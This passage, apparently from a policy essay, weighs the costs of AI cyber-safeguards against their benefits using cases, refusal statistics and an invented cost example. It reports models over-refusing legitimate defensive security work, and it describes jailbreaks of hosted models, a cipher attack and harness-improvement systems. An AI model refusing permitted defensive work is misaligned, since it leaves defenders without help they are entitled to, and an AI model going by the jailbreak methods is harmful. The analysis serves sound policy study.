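Hugging Face ran into this problem during the same incident. Its staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack with AI models hosted by commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own hardware, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say by how much. Bianco adds that most organizations couldn't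 have switched so quickly, because running such models isn't their business.

In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Hugging Face, more modestly, advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

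*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders. It analyzed 2,390 requests from a college competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them.

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
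| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a claim. Removing the claims from those requests lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks. This is a serious problem for an automated defensive agent, since its instructions will probably include a statement that it has permission.

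These figures may overstate how often the students got no help, because Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic answers as refusals. The models are also old, though newer models aren't necessarily more helpful with every task. The models in the competition refused none of the students' log-analysis requests, but the hosted models at Hugging Face blocked log analysis.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5's safeguards interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but specialists may be interrupted far more often. If security work made up 4% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the average could still be below 5%. Biologists did fare worse than average, because Anthropic initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. However, diverted requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users lose only the difference between the two models.

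Sometimes the older model refuses too. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a software developer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the developer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguards, the developer would have had to show identification, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. This is one person's experience, but few people would want safeguards to prevent such a routine repair.

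According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), even approved security researchers complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. They often need to write an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous and that a patch has fixed it. Some teams have moved to open-weight models as a result. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, adds that programs for vetted customers favor large companies. The volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software those companies use may not get in.

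The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest real example of a government overestimating a danger. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a jailbreak Amazon had found let Fable write proofs of concept, which defenders often use to understand and fix flaws. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using either model, and to comply, Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking for a reversal. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order on June 30, after CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

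Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and defenders lost access for little benefit. A short pause for testing can be reasonable, so the reversal doesn't prove that the government was wrong to act on what it knew at first. But officials had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak helped attackers, which made an overreaction more likely.

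Costs like these can change the decision in the invented example. Suppose that blocked defensive work leaves more flaws unpatched and raises the attackers' success rate by one percentage point. That adds two successful attacks a year, or $10 million, to the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards would then be worth their cost only if the probability that the model is at the level were above 39%. After a "below" result from the weak test, that probability is 24%, so the safeguards would no longer be justified.

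Some critics doubt that safeguards remove much of the danger. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers can use open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones, and will avoid closed models because their developers monitor them. If safeguards removed only 20% of the added loss in the example, they would be worth using only above a probability of 94%. If they removed less than about 19%, they would not be worth using at any probability.

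Saxe's argument is strongest for models that open-weight ones have already matched, and weaker for the most capable models, which were still well ahead in July. Attackers also don't always avoid closed models. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had used Anthropic's own. Driving such a group to a weaker model is a real but temporary benefit.

### Labelling a model because nobody can rule the level out

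Developers sometimes assign a model to a capability level because they can't show that the model falls below that level, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI compared the decision to one in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

The case for doing this is that failures in a test are poor evidence that a model lacks a capability, and that missing a dangerous model may be several times worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. Even Riegler and colleagues, who think policymakers rely too much on restricting individual models, accept that such restrictions are "a rational hedge" when a developer can't tell what others will get a model to do.

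The invented example supports this, but only when the test is poor.

| Policy | Average yearly gain compared with never using safeguards |
|---|---|
| Follow a test that catches 30% of at-level models | $3.9 million |
| Always apply the safeguards | $4.2 million |
| Follow a test that catches 70% of at-level models | $9.8 million |

Precaution does slightly better than acting on the results of the weak test and much worse than acting on those of the good one. A developer that relies on precaution would be better off improving its test if that cost less than about $5.6 million a year.

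A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability should also give a probability, because no test can rule a capability out completely. If the developer in the example thought there was a 5% chance that its model was at the level, safeguards would cost $15 million to save an expected $3.2 million. It would be sensible to treat the level as ruled out once the probability fell below 23%. OpenAI gave no probability for Astra in August, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it thought a Critical capability was likely or merely possible.

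A common objection to precautionary labels is that they carry less information. Suppose a developer uses the weak test on 100 models like the one in the example. It can't rule the level out for any of them, so it labels all 100, although only 30 belong there. An analyst who assumed every label was right would estimate a yearly loss of $100 million per model without safeguards, when the true average is $44 million. If the developer had labelled only the models that the test placed at the level, 72% of the labels would have been right, but it would have missed 21 of the 30 dangerous models.

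A developer can trigger safeguards without being certain that a model has a capability, and defenders of the practice can argue that triggering safeguards is the label's main purpose. But other people use the label too. A hospital deciding how urgently to replace old software would want to know whether a model can break into it or whether someone merely couldn't rule that out.

Separate labels for "demonstrated" and "not ruled out" would work better than a "Critical" label that the developer explains in a long document. Publishing the reasons seems to answer the objection as long as they are repeated with the label, but news reports and comparison tables tend to repeat only the word "Critical".

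Precautionary labels can also be temporary. OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. But if a developer never did the further testing, its models could keep precautionary labels indefinitely, and people would have good reason to take the next label less seriously.

### One model in two products

Developers usually assign a capability level to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but people use products built on those weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.2 versions of each. When Anthropic tested Fable with its safeguards set to block requests, it made no progress on the cyberattack tasks.

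An analyst who applied one level to both products would misjudge at least one of them. In the invented example, a model at the same level causes $100 million in yearly losses without safeguards and $36 million with them.

Testing only the protected product leads to the opposite mistake. Someone who saw Fable fail every cyber task might give it a low level, but an attacker who got past the safeguards would have nearly everything that Mythos can do. Such a bypass was plausible. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that, in a short initial test, UK AISI had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request.

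It is better to assign the level to the weights and then assess each product's safeguards and users separately. Anterola and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their estimates of harm. They write that the same model could be unacceptable with open weights or public access but potentially acceptable if only vetted users can reach it.

The June restrictions seem to have blurred this distinction. A jailbreak of Fable is little evidence about Mythos, whose approved users didn't need one for cyber work. There may have been a separate reason to restrict Mythos, since Axios also reports that officials were concerned about Chinese access to it. But the jailbreak called for better filters on Fable, while the concern about Chinese access called for stricter vetting for Mythos.

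### Labels that go out of date

A label can become wrong without any change to the model, because attackers' tools improve.

Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that automatically rewrites the harness around a model and keeps the changes that help. With an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The browser's developer confirmed all ten. The search used 192 high-end chips for a week, so few criminals could afford to repeat it, but they could reuse the finished harness if someone published it. The example shows how a better harness could make a model's label outdated, though it isn't a documented case because Riegler and colleagues don't report what level anyone had given the model beforehand.

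Suppose the developer in the invented example correctly labels a model "below" because attacks with it succeed 2% of the time, short of the 10% that defines the level. Once better tools raised the success rate to about 3.9%, safeguards would save more than the $15 million they cost, although the model would still be far below the level. If cheaper computing also doubled the number of attacks, safeguards would be worthwhile even sooner.

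Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed harness and token budget, which make results comparable but can't show whether attackers' tools have improved. Developers therefore also need to retest older models with the best tools now available and state when each label is due for review. Retesting is most useful for hosted models, because if an open-weight model's label changes, its developer can only warn people.

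Labels can also become too strict. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, partly by how much capability they add. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result about as easily. A jailbreak's score should therefore fall as public tools improve, and an evaluator who never updated it would overstate the danger. Similarly, once attackers can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere, the safeguards on an older model may prevent almost nothing while still burdening defenders.

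### Targets recorded as safe because they are confused

When the model is the target, a low attack success rate can come from incompetence instead of good safeguards. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists attack success rates of 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. All three models went along with the harmful requests, but their answers became vague or unintelligible within a few words. The researchers conclude that the attack works only on sufficiently powerful models, which may be why nobody had discovered it earlier.

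Someone choosing a model by success rates alone would think these three were perfectly protected. A developer could make a more expensive mistake by assuming its safeguards will work as well on a stronger model. In the invented example, suppose the developer tests its safeguards on a small model and 95% of jailbreaks fail, mostly because the model can't read them. It then assumes the safeguards will remove 95% of the added $80 million loss from its larger model, leaving $4 million. If the larger model can read the jailbreaks and half of them work, the safeguards might remove only half of the loss, leaving $40 million.

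Scoring errors can also make a target model look more vulnerable than it is. In Riegler and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, an AI judge gave attack success rates of 60.9% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. A human reader found that 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o produced usable harmful content, and that none of those on Claude did. A buyer who relied on the AI judge and rejected every model with a rate above 30% would have rejected Claude as well as GPT-4o.
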